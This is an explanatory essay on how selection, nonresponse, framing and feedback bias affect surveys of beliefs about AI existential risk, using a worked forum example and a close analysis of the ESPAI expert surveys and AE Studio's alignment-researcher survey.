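# Can a survey of beliefs be unbiased when a community recruits its own members and shows them the results?

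## What does it mean for a survey of beliefs to be unbiased?

Surveys of opinion on AI risk ask people how likely they think artificial intelligence is to cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Some organisers survey AI researchers, some survey forecasters, and others survey whoever they can easily reach, such as the readers of a forum, the audience at a talk or the staff of a company. A community survey recruits its respondents through the channels of one community. Its organisers often publish the results in those same channels, so members can read what their peers think before the next survey. Critics call such surveys biased. The word has an exact meaning in statistics, but applying it requires knowing whose beliefs the organisers wanted to describe and which statistic they wanted to describe them with.

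Suppose an online forum has 1,000 members, and its moderators want to know what chance the members give to an AI catastrophe before 2100, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This is usually called an existential risk. In fact, 600 members put the chance at 5% and 400 put it at 30%, so the mean belief is 15%. The moderators don't know this. They post a link to a survey, 400 people answer, and a week later the forum has a chart with the headline "Our community puts the risk at 20%".

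### Whose beliefs, and which number?

The target population is the whole group whose beliefs a survey claims to describe. For the forum, this group seems obvious because the moderators have a membership list, but most surveys have no such list. *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (2024) explains that organisers usually define the target population as a concept, such as all adults in Massachusetts. They then look for a sampling frame, which is a list or channel that reaches those people. The frame never matches the target population exactly. For example, a link on the forum's front page will reach some non-members and miss some members who have stopped visiting.

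"Our community" is also ambiguous. It could mean the 1,000 members, the few dozen who post every week, or everyone who works on AI safety. The word "representative" can be unclear too. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but the papers used the term inconsistently.

The choice of which aggregate result to publish can also bias a survey. An aggregate result is any summary of many answers, such as a mean, a median or a chart of the distribution. Among the forum's 1,000 members, the mean estimate of the risk is 15%, the median is 5%, and 40% of members put the risk above 10%. All three figures are correct, but a moderator who wanted to calm people down could publish only the median, and one who wanted to alarm them could publish only the 40% figure.

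The event also needs a careful definition. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A member who expects AI systems to replace humanity and then flourish might count that as a catastrophe under the forum's wording but not under Bostrom's.

Professional researchers can also misreport what their survey measured. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked its panelists about a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute's report first presented their answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. But the panelists had predicted what share of LEAP panelists would say, when the time came, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to what had happened. Someone who was sure that 23% of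 panelists would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, even if they thought it had almost no chance of being the most popular choice. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, discusses the problem, and a comment under *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute then corrected its wording.

### Bias and random error

Suppose the moderators had drawn 100 names at random from the membership list and everyone had answered. The sample mean would almost certainly still have differed from 15%, because a random draw can include slightly too many or too few worried members. This variation is called random error, and it would leave about 19 draws in 20 with a mean between 12.7% and 17.3%. The procedure is nevertheless unbiased, because the means would average 15% over many draws.

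Bias is the part that does not average out:

bias = (average estimate over many repetitions of the same procedure) − (true value of the quantity)

The mean squared error of an estimate, the average of its squared errors, equals the square of its bias plus its variance, which measures random scatter. The random draw of 100 has zero bias and a typical error of a little over one percentage point. If the posted link would attract the same mix of people every time, the forum's survey has a bias of five points, and repeating the survey will not reduce it.

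A larger sample does not reduce bias, and it can make the wrong answer look more certain. The textbook formula gives the forum's 400 answers a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18.8% to 21.2%, which excludes the true value. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) points out that such intervals capture only sampling error. *balance* (2023) recounts the classic example, the Literary Digest poll of 1936, in which the magazine sampled 10 million people from a skewed frame and predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election. Averaging several polls does not remove a bias they share. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017), which analyzes US election polling, treats bias as the systematic error common to all the polls of an election.

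### How 15% turned into 20%

Survey methodologists sort errors into two groups. *Total survey error*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes these as problems with who you talk to and problems with what you learn from those conversations.

The forum's five-point error came entirely from who answered. Of the 400 worried members, 240 filled in the survey; of the 600 others, only 160 did. This is selection bias, the error that arises because the people who answer differ in their beliefs from the target population. It moved the median even further than the mean, from 5% to 30%. Where everyone received an invitation and some ignored it, the result is nonresponse bias, which is one part of selection bias. Had the moderators posted the link only in a discussion thread about extinction, many of the calmer members would never have seen it, and that would be selection bias without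 any refusal. (The next section gives the formulas.)

If the moderators keep the same 400 respondents but add an alarming preamble to the question, and the 160 calmer respondents write 10% instead of 5%, the mean rises to 22%. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording, format or order of the questions, though psychologists also use the term more narrowly. Framing can also change the sample, because people who object to the questions may refuse to answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, prints a reply from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

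A feedback effect is a change in answers that comes from seeing an aggregate result. Suppose the moderators print last year's chart above the question, and a member who privately thinks 5% sees that the average was 20% and writes 12%. The member may have revised the belief itself, reasoning that 400 people who think about AI a lot probably know something. This is informational influence. Or the member may still believe 5% and write 12% to avoid standing out, which is conformity. *Rationalizing systematic discrepancies between election outcomes and opinion polls* (2022) attributes a similar distinction to the psychologist Serge Moscovici, between complying with a group and being converted by it. The moderators cannot tell which happened from the form, because the member writes the same number in both cases.

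A publication effect is a change in people's answers because they expect the results to be made public. It can occur even if they never see a chart. A member who thinks a newspaper will quote the average might answer 50% to raise the alarm, while another might answer 1% to protect the forum from ridicule.

A survey can have several of these problems at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes polls of an audience at Harvard before and after a talk arguing that AI poses an existential risk. The paper notes that the roughly 180 attendees had chosen to come to an event with a provocative title, that only some of them completed the surveys, that those who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to give higher numbers, and that respondents had to assume AI development would go ahead largely unimpeded.

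### Describing a group and finding the truth

If the moderators fixed every problem with the survey and all 1,000 members answered a neutral question honestly, a mean answer of 15% would describe the forum's beliefs perfectly. The actual chance of a catastrophe could still be far from 15%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own survey of 272 AI experts, whose figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

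A survey can record a group's beliefs accurately and still collect poor forecasts. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who had unusually good records in forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%. One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but across four measures of AI progress the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Mistaken beliefs are enough to explain these results, without any error in how the organisers recorded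 them.

A skewed sample can also give a better forecast than the full sample it came from. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) uses US surveys that asked people which candidate would carry their state, as well as how they meant to vote. It makes forecasts from the expectations of one party's supporters alone, corrected for that party's usual optimism. The forecasts based on Republicans missed the vote share by 4.8 percentage points on average, against 5.4 for forecasts based on the voting intentions of the full sample. Democrats' expectations also did better than full-sample intentions. A question about the world can draw on what people know about their friends and neighbours, even when everyone surveyed wants the same result.

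In the forum too, a survey that describes members less accurately can estimate the risk more accurately. Suppose the 400 worried members are better informed, and the best estimate from the available evidence is 25%. The skewed survey's 20% is then closer to that estimate than 15% is, even though 15% describes the members better. Informational influence spoils a measurement of what members thought before they saw the chart, but it may move their beliefs either closer to the truth or further from it.

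### Why nobody can score the answer in time

Rothschild and Wolfers could correct for partisan optimism because they had more than 300 state races with known results, but no such record exists for human extinction. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since the bettor could not collect either way. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act on the answer.

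Even if humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which camp in the forum was right. Survival is 95% likely on the calmer view and 70% likely on the worried one, so it would favour the calmer view by a ratio of 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who started out undecided between the two would end up at 58% to 42%. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so any score that people can compute rewards whoever gave extinction the lowest probability.

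So far, accuracy on questions that resolve sooner hasn't been a useful guide to whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. In a first test, using the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on the various long-term risks. More questions will resolve in 2030. Until there is a better test, we can check, at least in principle, whether a survey of extinction estimates accurately describes a group's beliefs, but we can hardly check whether those estimates accurately measure the danger.

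### When a result reaches a respondent

Feedback can only change an answer that a respondent has yet to give, so timing matters a great deal.

The most exposed respondents have already seen a result when they first answer. The chart may appear above the question, or they may remember it from last year. Organisers who want to avoid this try to collect an independent first answer, which they record before the respondent sees anyone else's answer to that question. This standard is hard to meet in a community that reads its own surveys, because a member who studied last year's chart cannot give an independent first answer to the same question this year.

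In other designs, participants answer, see other people's responses, and can then answer again. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings, see their peers' responses and may then revise over further rounds. In laboratory experiments such as the one in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), participants also give an estimate before seeing someone else's. Because these designs record the first answer, researchers can compare it with the second to see how far people moved, though the comparison alone does not show why they moved.

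The third possibility is to show results only after the last answer. A chart that nobody sees until a wave (one round of a repeated survey) has closed cannot have altered any answer in that wave. Showing each person the running totals on submission while the survey is still open does not meet this condition, because an early respondent can post them in the forum, where later respondents may see them before answering.

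Promising to show participants the results can affect a survey even if the chart itself is properly delayed. AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!*, for example, offered participants a report comparing them with their field. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, pooled randomised trials of such offers. In two online trials with 2,884 people, offering the results multiplied the odds of a response by 1.36, which would raise a response rate of 20% to about 25%. Thirteen postal trials showed no clear effect. The reviewers counted replies and did not compare beliefs, so it remains unknown whether the extra respondents would change a survey's average answer, or in which direction. Expecting the results to be published can also change how people answer, and delaying the chart does not prevent this.

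Once a survey publishes a result, people may see it before the next wave. LEAP collects forecasts every month, and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes them wave by wave, as in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Suppose the forum's average goes from 20% this year to 24% next year. Perhaps AI advanced and members drew their own conclusions, or perhaps they read the chart and moved towards the worried camp. The average would also rise to 24% if no member changed their mind but the worried camp supplied 76 of every 100 respondents instead of 60. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) describes this problem in an open survey on the city budget of Austin, Texas. Opinions on the police department shifted sharply, and the researchers could not tell whether residents had changed their views or different residents had responded. Following the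 same named people from wave to wave rules out a change in who responds, but those people are also the most likely to have read the previous results.

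## How far can the choice to respond distort a result?

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Two months earlier, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had published the latest wave of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it ran in December 2024. About a tenth of the people it contacted responded. The median answer to a question about human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania.

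Such figures describe only the researchers who answered, though news stories usually attribute them to "AI researchers". In ESPAI's latest wave, nine in ten of those invited did not answer. Simple algebra can show how much their answers could have changed the result.

### The people who stayed silent

Call the response rate r, the respondents' mean answer R, and the mean that the nonrespondents would have given N. The true mean of the population mixes the two groups in proportion to their size:

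true mean = r × R + (1 − r) × N

The organisers only know R, so they publish that. Subtracting the true mean from R gives the error:

error = (1 − r) × (R − N)

The error is the nonresponse rate multiplied by the gap between respondents and nonrespondents. If the same kinds of people would answer every time, this error is also the bias.

In the forum from the previous section, 400 of 1,000 members answered, and their mean was 20%. The 600 who stayed silent included 160 of the worried members, who believed 30%, and 440 of the calmer ones, who believed 5%, so the silent group's mean was about 11.7%. The gap between the two groups' means is 8.3 points, and multiplying it by 0.6, the share of members who stayed silent, gives the five-point error.

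A low response rate doesn't bias the mean if respondents and nonrespondents have the same average answer, but a high response rate can still leave a serious error if the gap between them is wide. If 90% of people answer and the gap is 50 points, the published mean is off by five points, as much as in the forum. Organisers know the response rate but almost never know the gap, which is why arguments about nonresponse tend to last so long.

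### How a small correlation becomes a large error

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published another way of writing the same error, which makes it easier to see how little selection it takes to spoil a survey. Let f be the share of the population that answered. Give each person a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they did not, and let ρ be the correlation between that number and the person's belief, across the whole population. Let σ be the standard deviation of the beliefs, a measure of how widely they are spread. Then:

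error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The respondents' mean minus the population mean equals the covariance between answering and belief, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of belief is σ. Answering equals 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula above, which holds exactly for any single survey, with no assumptions about how people came to answer.

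Suppose that 15% of a population answers a yes-or-no question about a view that half the population holds, and that the correlation between holding the view and answering is 0.05. Then σ is 0.5 and the error is 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.5, or about 0.06, so about 56% of respondents hold the view, compared with 50% of the population.

A correlation of 0.05 between holding a view and answering the survey means that 16.8% of the people who hold the view answered, against 13.2% of the others. No organiser would notice such a small difference, but it makes the result much less accurate than a random draw would. If someone drew 2,778 names at random from 18,459 (the numbers from ESPAI's 2023 wave) and everyone drawn answered, the correlation would typically be about 0.007 in either direction, and the error would be under one percentage point. With a correlation of 0.05, those 2,778 answers are about as accurate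 as a random sample of 70 people.

Surveying a larger population does not reduce the error either. If the correlation and the share who answer are the same, the error is the same for 1,000 forum members as for a million programmers.

### How ESPAI found its respondents

The 2023 wave is the best documented. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of the emails they sent, 1,607 bounced, which left 18,459 people. Of these, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

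This is a much better start than posting a link, because the organisers had a list, wrote to each person individually, and knew who had not replied. They also tried to give people reasons to answer that had nothing to do with their opinions. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, and they sent several reminders to people who did not reply.

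The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier ESPAI results, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. These comparisons cover the nonrespondents' backgrounds but not their views on extinction, which could not be looked up.

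### What the missing 85% could change

The most cautious approach assumes nothing about the nonrespondents. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. Suppose exactly half did. At a 15% response rate, they make up 7.5% of the people invited. If every nonrespondent would have answered below 5%, the true share is 7.5%. If every nonrespondent would have answered 5% or more, it is 7.5% plus 85%, or 92.5%. The survey cannot narrow this range without further assumptions. Even a unanimous result at this response rate could not prove that most of the field agreed. In the 2024 wave, a tenth responded, so the same range runs from 5% to 95%.

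The extreme cases are implausible, so it is more useful to ask how much response rates would have to differ to change the conclusion. Suppose people who hold a view are k times as likely to answer as people who don't. The odds of holding the view in the population are then the odds among respondents divided by k. If 40% of respondents hold the view, their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. With k = 3, the population odds are 0.22, or about 18% of the population.

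The same calculation works for two of ESPAI's 2023 results, both about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. About 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least a 10% chance, close to the 40% in the example.

| How likely holders of the view were to answer, relative to others | True share if 40% of respondents hold it | True share if 58% of respondents hold it |
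|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% | 67% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% | 48% |
| Twice as likely | 25% | 41% |
| Three times as likely | 18% | 31% |

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a post presenting the survey's results, drew an argument in the comments about the 15% response rate. A commenter called lilly doubted that the survey could show much about the field, because unconcerned researchers might not have opened it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how large the effect was supposed to be. Christiano argued that even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, a reported 40% who were concerned would fall to roughly 20%, a significant revision but comparable to the survey's other sources of error. A factor of three, which would mean that about 33% of concerned researchers answered and 11% of the rest,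 seemed implausibly large to Christiano because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences in response between demographic groups were around 1.5 to 1. Christiano expected a similar difference between opinion groups, in either direction, so that 40% might really be 30% or 50%.

Christiano's estimate seems reasonable, but it casts more doubt on the most quoted result than on the one Christiano was discussing. If researchers who give at least 5% are 1.37 times as likely to answer as the others, they make up only half of the field, and at any higher ratio the median for the whole field is below 5%. So selection that Christiano considered plausible is enough to overturn the claim that the typical AI researcher sees at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Overturning the weaker claim that a large minority does would take much stronger selection, because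 even at a ratio of three to one, almost a third of the field would give 5% or more.

The same check works for the mean. The extinction question came in three wordings, and the most widely asked had a mean answer of 16.2%. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard deviation of 23 points. If beliefs across the whole field vary about as much, a correlation of 0.05 would raise the mean by 2.7 points, so the true mean would be about 13.5%. For the true mean to be as low as 5%, the nonrespondents would have to average 3%, less than a fifth of the respondents' mean.

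Selection can be far stronger when people know the topic beforehand. Before the Harvard talk on existential risk, the audience answered a question adapted from ESPAI's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5%. The median was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among ESPAI's respondents. Self-selection probably does not explain the whole difference, because the audience came from a different population, answered a slightly different question by choosing between ranges, and did so more than two years later. Still, the comparison suggests that ESPAI's organisers were right to keep the word "extinction" out of their invitation.

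### The case for the 5% median

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gave the fullest defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, part of which concerns people who saw the questions and left. About 3,270 people opened the 2023 survey, and 492 answered nothing. They could see only the first three pages without answering, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

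In the worst case, all 492 people who left early would have answered below 5%, and including them would lower the share of people at 5% or more from 58% to 49%. That assumption is extreme, so early departures are unlikely to have moved the median by themselves. This argument is weaker for the 2022 wave, where only 73% of the 738 respondents finished.

Grace also considers whether recipients recognised the organisers and guessed what the survey would ask. In 2022 AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates did not differ systematically, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment. The 2016 wave is better evidence, because AI Impacts was almost unknown then, yet the response rate was somewhat higher and the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes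 was already 5%.

Critics most often suspect that people from the AI safety community were especially eager to take part. Grace accepts that they probably did respond more often, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly everyone in the safety community would presumably choose that answer. Even if everyone in that 10.3% had put the risk at 5% or more, and all of them were removed, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have put it at 5% or more, so the median would still be at least 5%.

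Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought about these impacts only "a little" or "very little". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey out of alarm about it.

They were still volunteers, though. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers who have hardly thought about the question, 400 would say 5% if asked and 600 would say 1%. Their median is 1%. If 80 of the first group and 70 of the second fill in the survey, the response rate is 15% and the median answer is 5%. Dividing respondents into subgroups can show that the result did not come from just one kind of person, but it cannot show what the people missing from each subgroup would have said. For this survey, the example is somewhat contrived, because it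 needs response rates of 20% and 12%, and it is hard to see why a vague hunch about extinction would affect whether someone accepts $50 to answer questions about AI progress.

Thinking more about the subject did go with higher estimates. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it had a median of 9% on the extinction questions. If interest in the topic also makes people likelier to answer, it will push the survey's figures up somewhat. Grace and colleagues warn against reading too much into the pattern, since worry may be the reason why some people think about AI so much. (One number in their paper is best ignored. A table shows 71% of the people who had thought more giving extremely bad outcomes over a 10% chance, while another table puts that group's median at 5%. Both cannot be right.)

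The demographic comparison is also somewhat reassuring. Industry researchers were underrepresented, but their median answer on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for academics. Highly cited authors were less likely to respond, but 59% of those who did gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about the same share as among other researchers. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median, 10%, so underrepresenting them would lower the overall figure. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population.

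All of this would be enough if, within each group, those who answered held the same beliefs as those who didn't. Survey statisticians make that assumption whenever they reweight a sample to match a population. In the forum, the assumption would fail completely if worried and calm members had the same mix of ages, jobs and nationalities. The moderators could then match their sample to the membership on all three and still publish 20%.

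### The researchers who said no

These checks would miss someone like Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he received the 2023 invitation, read the questions and declined. He objected that many questions, as in previous years, came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. People who know the earlier waves can recognize the subject even from a vague invitation, and every round of publicity adds to their number.

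The other critics in the article illustrate different problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, generally doesn't answer requests for work from strangers, and ignored the invitation for that reason. Refusals of that sort cause bias only if people who get many requests hold different views from people who don't. Mitchell suspected that the survey would attract junior researchers and those keen to be heard. Mitchell also objected that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. That objection concerns the choice of population, so even a full response would not answer it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, calling the extinction questions baseless speculation. Van Erven's answers are in the data, so disliking the survey did not always keep people out.

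Suppose some nonrespondents refused on principle, as Dietterich did, and would all have answered below 5%, while the rest held the same views as the respondents. The median for the whole field would fall below 5%, changing the headline result, once the refusers made up about 16% of the nonrespondents. Grace mentions a figure of something like 10%, from what the FAQ calls a tiny informal poll, and thinks even that is unlikely. At 10%, the share of the field giving at least 5% would be 53%, so the median would not fall below 5%.

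The evidence behind the 10% is thin. In the 2024 wave, AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link where they could say why. Out of tens of thousands of recipients, 12 used it. Two of the 12 said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One mentioned advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other mentioned long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. Two in 12 is 17%, but 12 replies are too few to estimate the real proportion reliably. Grace also points out that "I don't have time" is not necessarily a neutral reason, since the same person might have found time if the subject had worried them more.

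Lilly made a related point about the response rate, noting that several leading medical journals ask for at least 60% before they will publish a survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. ESPAI's 15% was therefore respectable for its size, but that doesn't show whether the people who answered were typical researchers. If the correlation between belief and answering stayed the same, a 60% response rate would reduce the error to about a third of what it is at 15%.

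Grace asked where lilly got the idea that many AI researchers were unconcerned, and why that source should be less biased than the survey. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results did not match the level of concern among friends and colleagues in the field. This source is probably no less biased, because a professor's friends and colleagues are also a sample, but one that was not drawn from a list of names and has no response rate.

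### Asking the nonrespondents

Surveyors can estimate the gap in the first formula by questioning a random sample of the people who didn't respond, though it is difficult to get all of them to answer. If the forum's moderators had picked 60 of the 600 silent members at random and persuaded them all to answer, they would have found a mean of around 11.7%. Weighting the two groups by size, 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 11.7%, would then have given the mean for all members, about 15%.

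Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this with their survey of 2012 and 2013, one of the first to ask AI experts when machines would reach human level and how that would turn out. They had more reason than most to worry about selection, because they had chosen groups that were likely to disagree. As *Future progress in artificial intelligence* explains, one group came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki. Most of them did no technical work, and many were sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. Another group came from a Greek professional association that admits only published AI researchers, and a third was the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Even if everyone answers honestly, the average across such groups depends on how many people in each one reply.

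Hubert Dreyfus, whose refusal the previous section quoted, had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, so the organisers knew that at least one prominent sceptic was missing from their results. They picked 28 nonrespondents and pressed them to answer, and three did. Because the other 25 did not answer, the follow-up had the same problem as the survey it was supposed to check, and three answers could have revealed only an enormous difference between respondents and nonrespondents.

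Paying researchers might raise the response rate more than pleading with them. Lilly suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that AI Impacts had already tried $100 and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. Christiano agreed that a smaller sample with higher pay would be a good way to measure the effect of nonresponse. By 2025, Grace was also listing much larger payments than $50 to some respondents as a possible improvement.

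### Did researchers become more worried?

Christiano also argued that nonresponse does less damage to comparisons over time. If the same kinds of people are missing from every wave, the error is roughly the same each time and cancels out when the waves are compared. The 2022 and 2023 waves fit that description fairly well, with response rates of 17% and 15%. The organisers went from two venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. The wording that had a mean of 16.2% in 2023 had a mean of 15.7% in 2022, and its median was 5% in both years.

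The 2024 wave is harder to compare. Its median of 10% is not clearly a doubling, because one of the three wordings used in 2023 already had a median of 10%. The mean rose 1.8 points, from 16.2% to 18%. The response rate f fell from 15% to about 10%, which raises the multiplier √((1 − f)/f) from 2.4 to 3, so the same correlation between belief and answering produces an error about a quarter larger. Even if the 2023 sample had been perfectly representative and no researcher had changed their mind since, a correlation of 0.026 in 2024 would be enough to raise the mean by 1.8 points.

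## What changes when a community surveys its own members?

If all 1,000 forum members had answered, the moderators would have found the correct mean for the forum, 15%. Readers could still have been badly wrong if they took that number as the view of people who know a lot about AI. People join a forum about AI risk partly because AI risk worries them, so members differ from outsiders in the belief the moderators want to measure.

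Suppose the forum draws its members from 10,000 people who work with AI. Of these, 1,000 put the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and 9,000 put it at 5%, so their mean is 7.5%. If 400 of the worried people and 600 of the others join, the worried people are six times as likely to be members, and the forum's mean is 15%, twice that of the whole group. This is selection bias if the survey is used to describe all 10,000. Reminders and payments cannot reduce it, because people who didn't join the forum were never invited to take the survey.

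The effects of selection at each stage also multiply. Among the 10,000, the odds of being worried were 1 to 9. Joining multiplied them by 6, so the odds in the forum were 4 to 6. Worried members were then 2.25 times as likely to fill in the survey (60% against 27%), which made the odds among respondents 6 to 4. Together, the two stages multiplied the odds by 13.5. The published 20% was five points too high for the forum and 12.5 points too high for the 10,000.

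Some of the 400 worried members may have arrived calm and become worried by reading the forum. A single survey cannot show how many. (People who read the same posts can also make the same mistakes, which matters when someone uses their average as a forecast.)

A clear membership rule would at least tell readers which group a survey result describes. ESPAI has one, since anyone can check whether a researcher published at one of six venues in 2022 without knowing what that researcher believes. Communities that form around a concern rarely have such a rule. The blogger titotal has pointed out that people who worry about present-day harms from AI, but doubt that human-level AI is near, often call themselves AI ethicists rather than AI safety researchers, in which case the label sorts people by belief.

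### Who counts as an alignment researcher?

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company fairly new to the field, surveyed two overlapping communities. One survey was for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The other was for effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting links on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where both communities gather. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists answered.

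AE Studio promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation of the respondent's choice for each alignment researcher who completed the survey, and asked readers to share the link with colleagues. It made a similar offer to the effective altruists, with a wider choice of charities. Donations to AI safety organisations may have particularly attracted people who wanted those organisations to have more money. ESPAI's $50 went to the respondents themselves, so it could also appeal to a researcher who thought AI safety a waste of money.

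Before the survey closed, a reader asked whether someone who had taken an introductory course, or someone who had never posted on LessWrong, qualified. AE Studio answered that the form would ask about such things and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part. Its rule for donations was much narrower, requiring alignment researchers to have current grant funding and effective altruists to spend more than five hours a week on a specific cause.

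When the results came out, one reader doubted that the respondents were who most people would picture on hearing "alignment researchers" or "leaders of alignment organisations". This reader had started the survey but abandoned it, partly because a survey by a little-known company seemed unlikely to attract a useful sample. The reader guessed that the respondents were mostly junior people who placed a low value on their time, and that many of the organisations they led were small or informal.

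AE Studio replied that about 80% of its alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It listed more than 20 organisations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It also argued that $40 for 15 minutes came to $160 an hour, a rate that more than just beginners would accept.

The reply shows that AE Studio reached working researchers, but not that it reached a typical mix of them. One employee is enough to put OpenAI on the list. About 18% of the alignment respondents (around 22 people) said they led or helped to lead an organisation, but the critic's complaint was about the size of those organisations. Only about 40% had worked in the field for two years or more, and most were under 30. Two training programmes for newcomers, AI Safety Camp and MATS, received 63 of the 93 donations that alignment researchers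 directed. All this fits the critic's guess, but it would also fit a representative sample of a young, fast-growing field. Settling the matter would require an independent count of alignment researchers by seniority. Another reader asked how many there were in total and what share AE Studio had reached. Nobody can calculate a response rate, because the survey used an open link and had no list of the researchers it was meant to reach.

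### Members who misjudged their own community

AE Studio asked many of its questions twice, first about respondents' own views and later about what they thought their community believed. On average, effective altruists rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 for how promising it was as a cause, and predicted that the community would rate it 4.43. About a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on longtermist causes, which aim to improve the far future, but more than 40% thought the community agreed.

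The comparison on longtermism is weaker than it looks. Respondents rated their agreement that the community *as a whole* held a view, rather than estimating what share of members held it. If 60% of members hold a view and everyone knows this, 100% will agree that the community holds it, a gap of 40 points even though nobody is mistaken. AE Studio itself suggested that a better tool would let people predict the whole distribution of answers.

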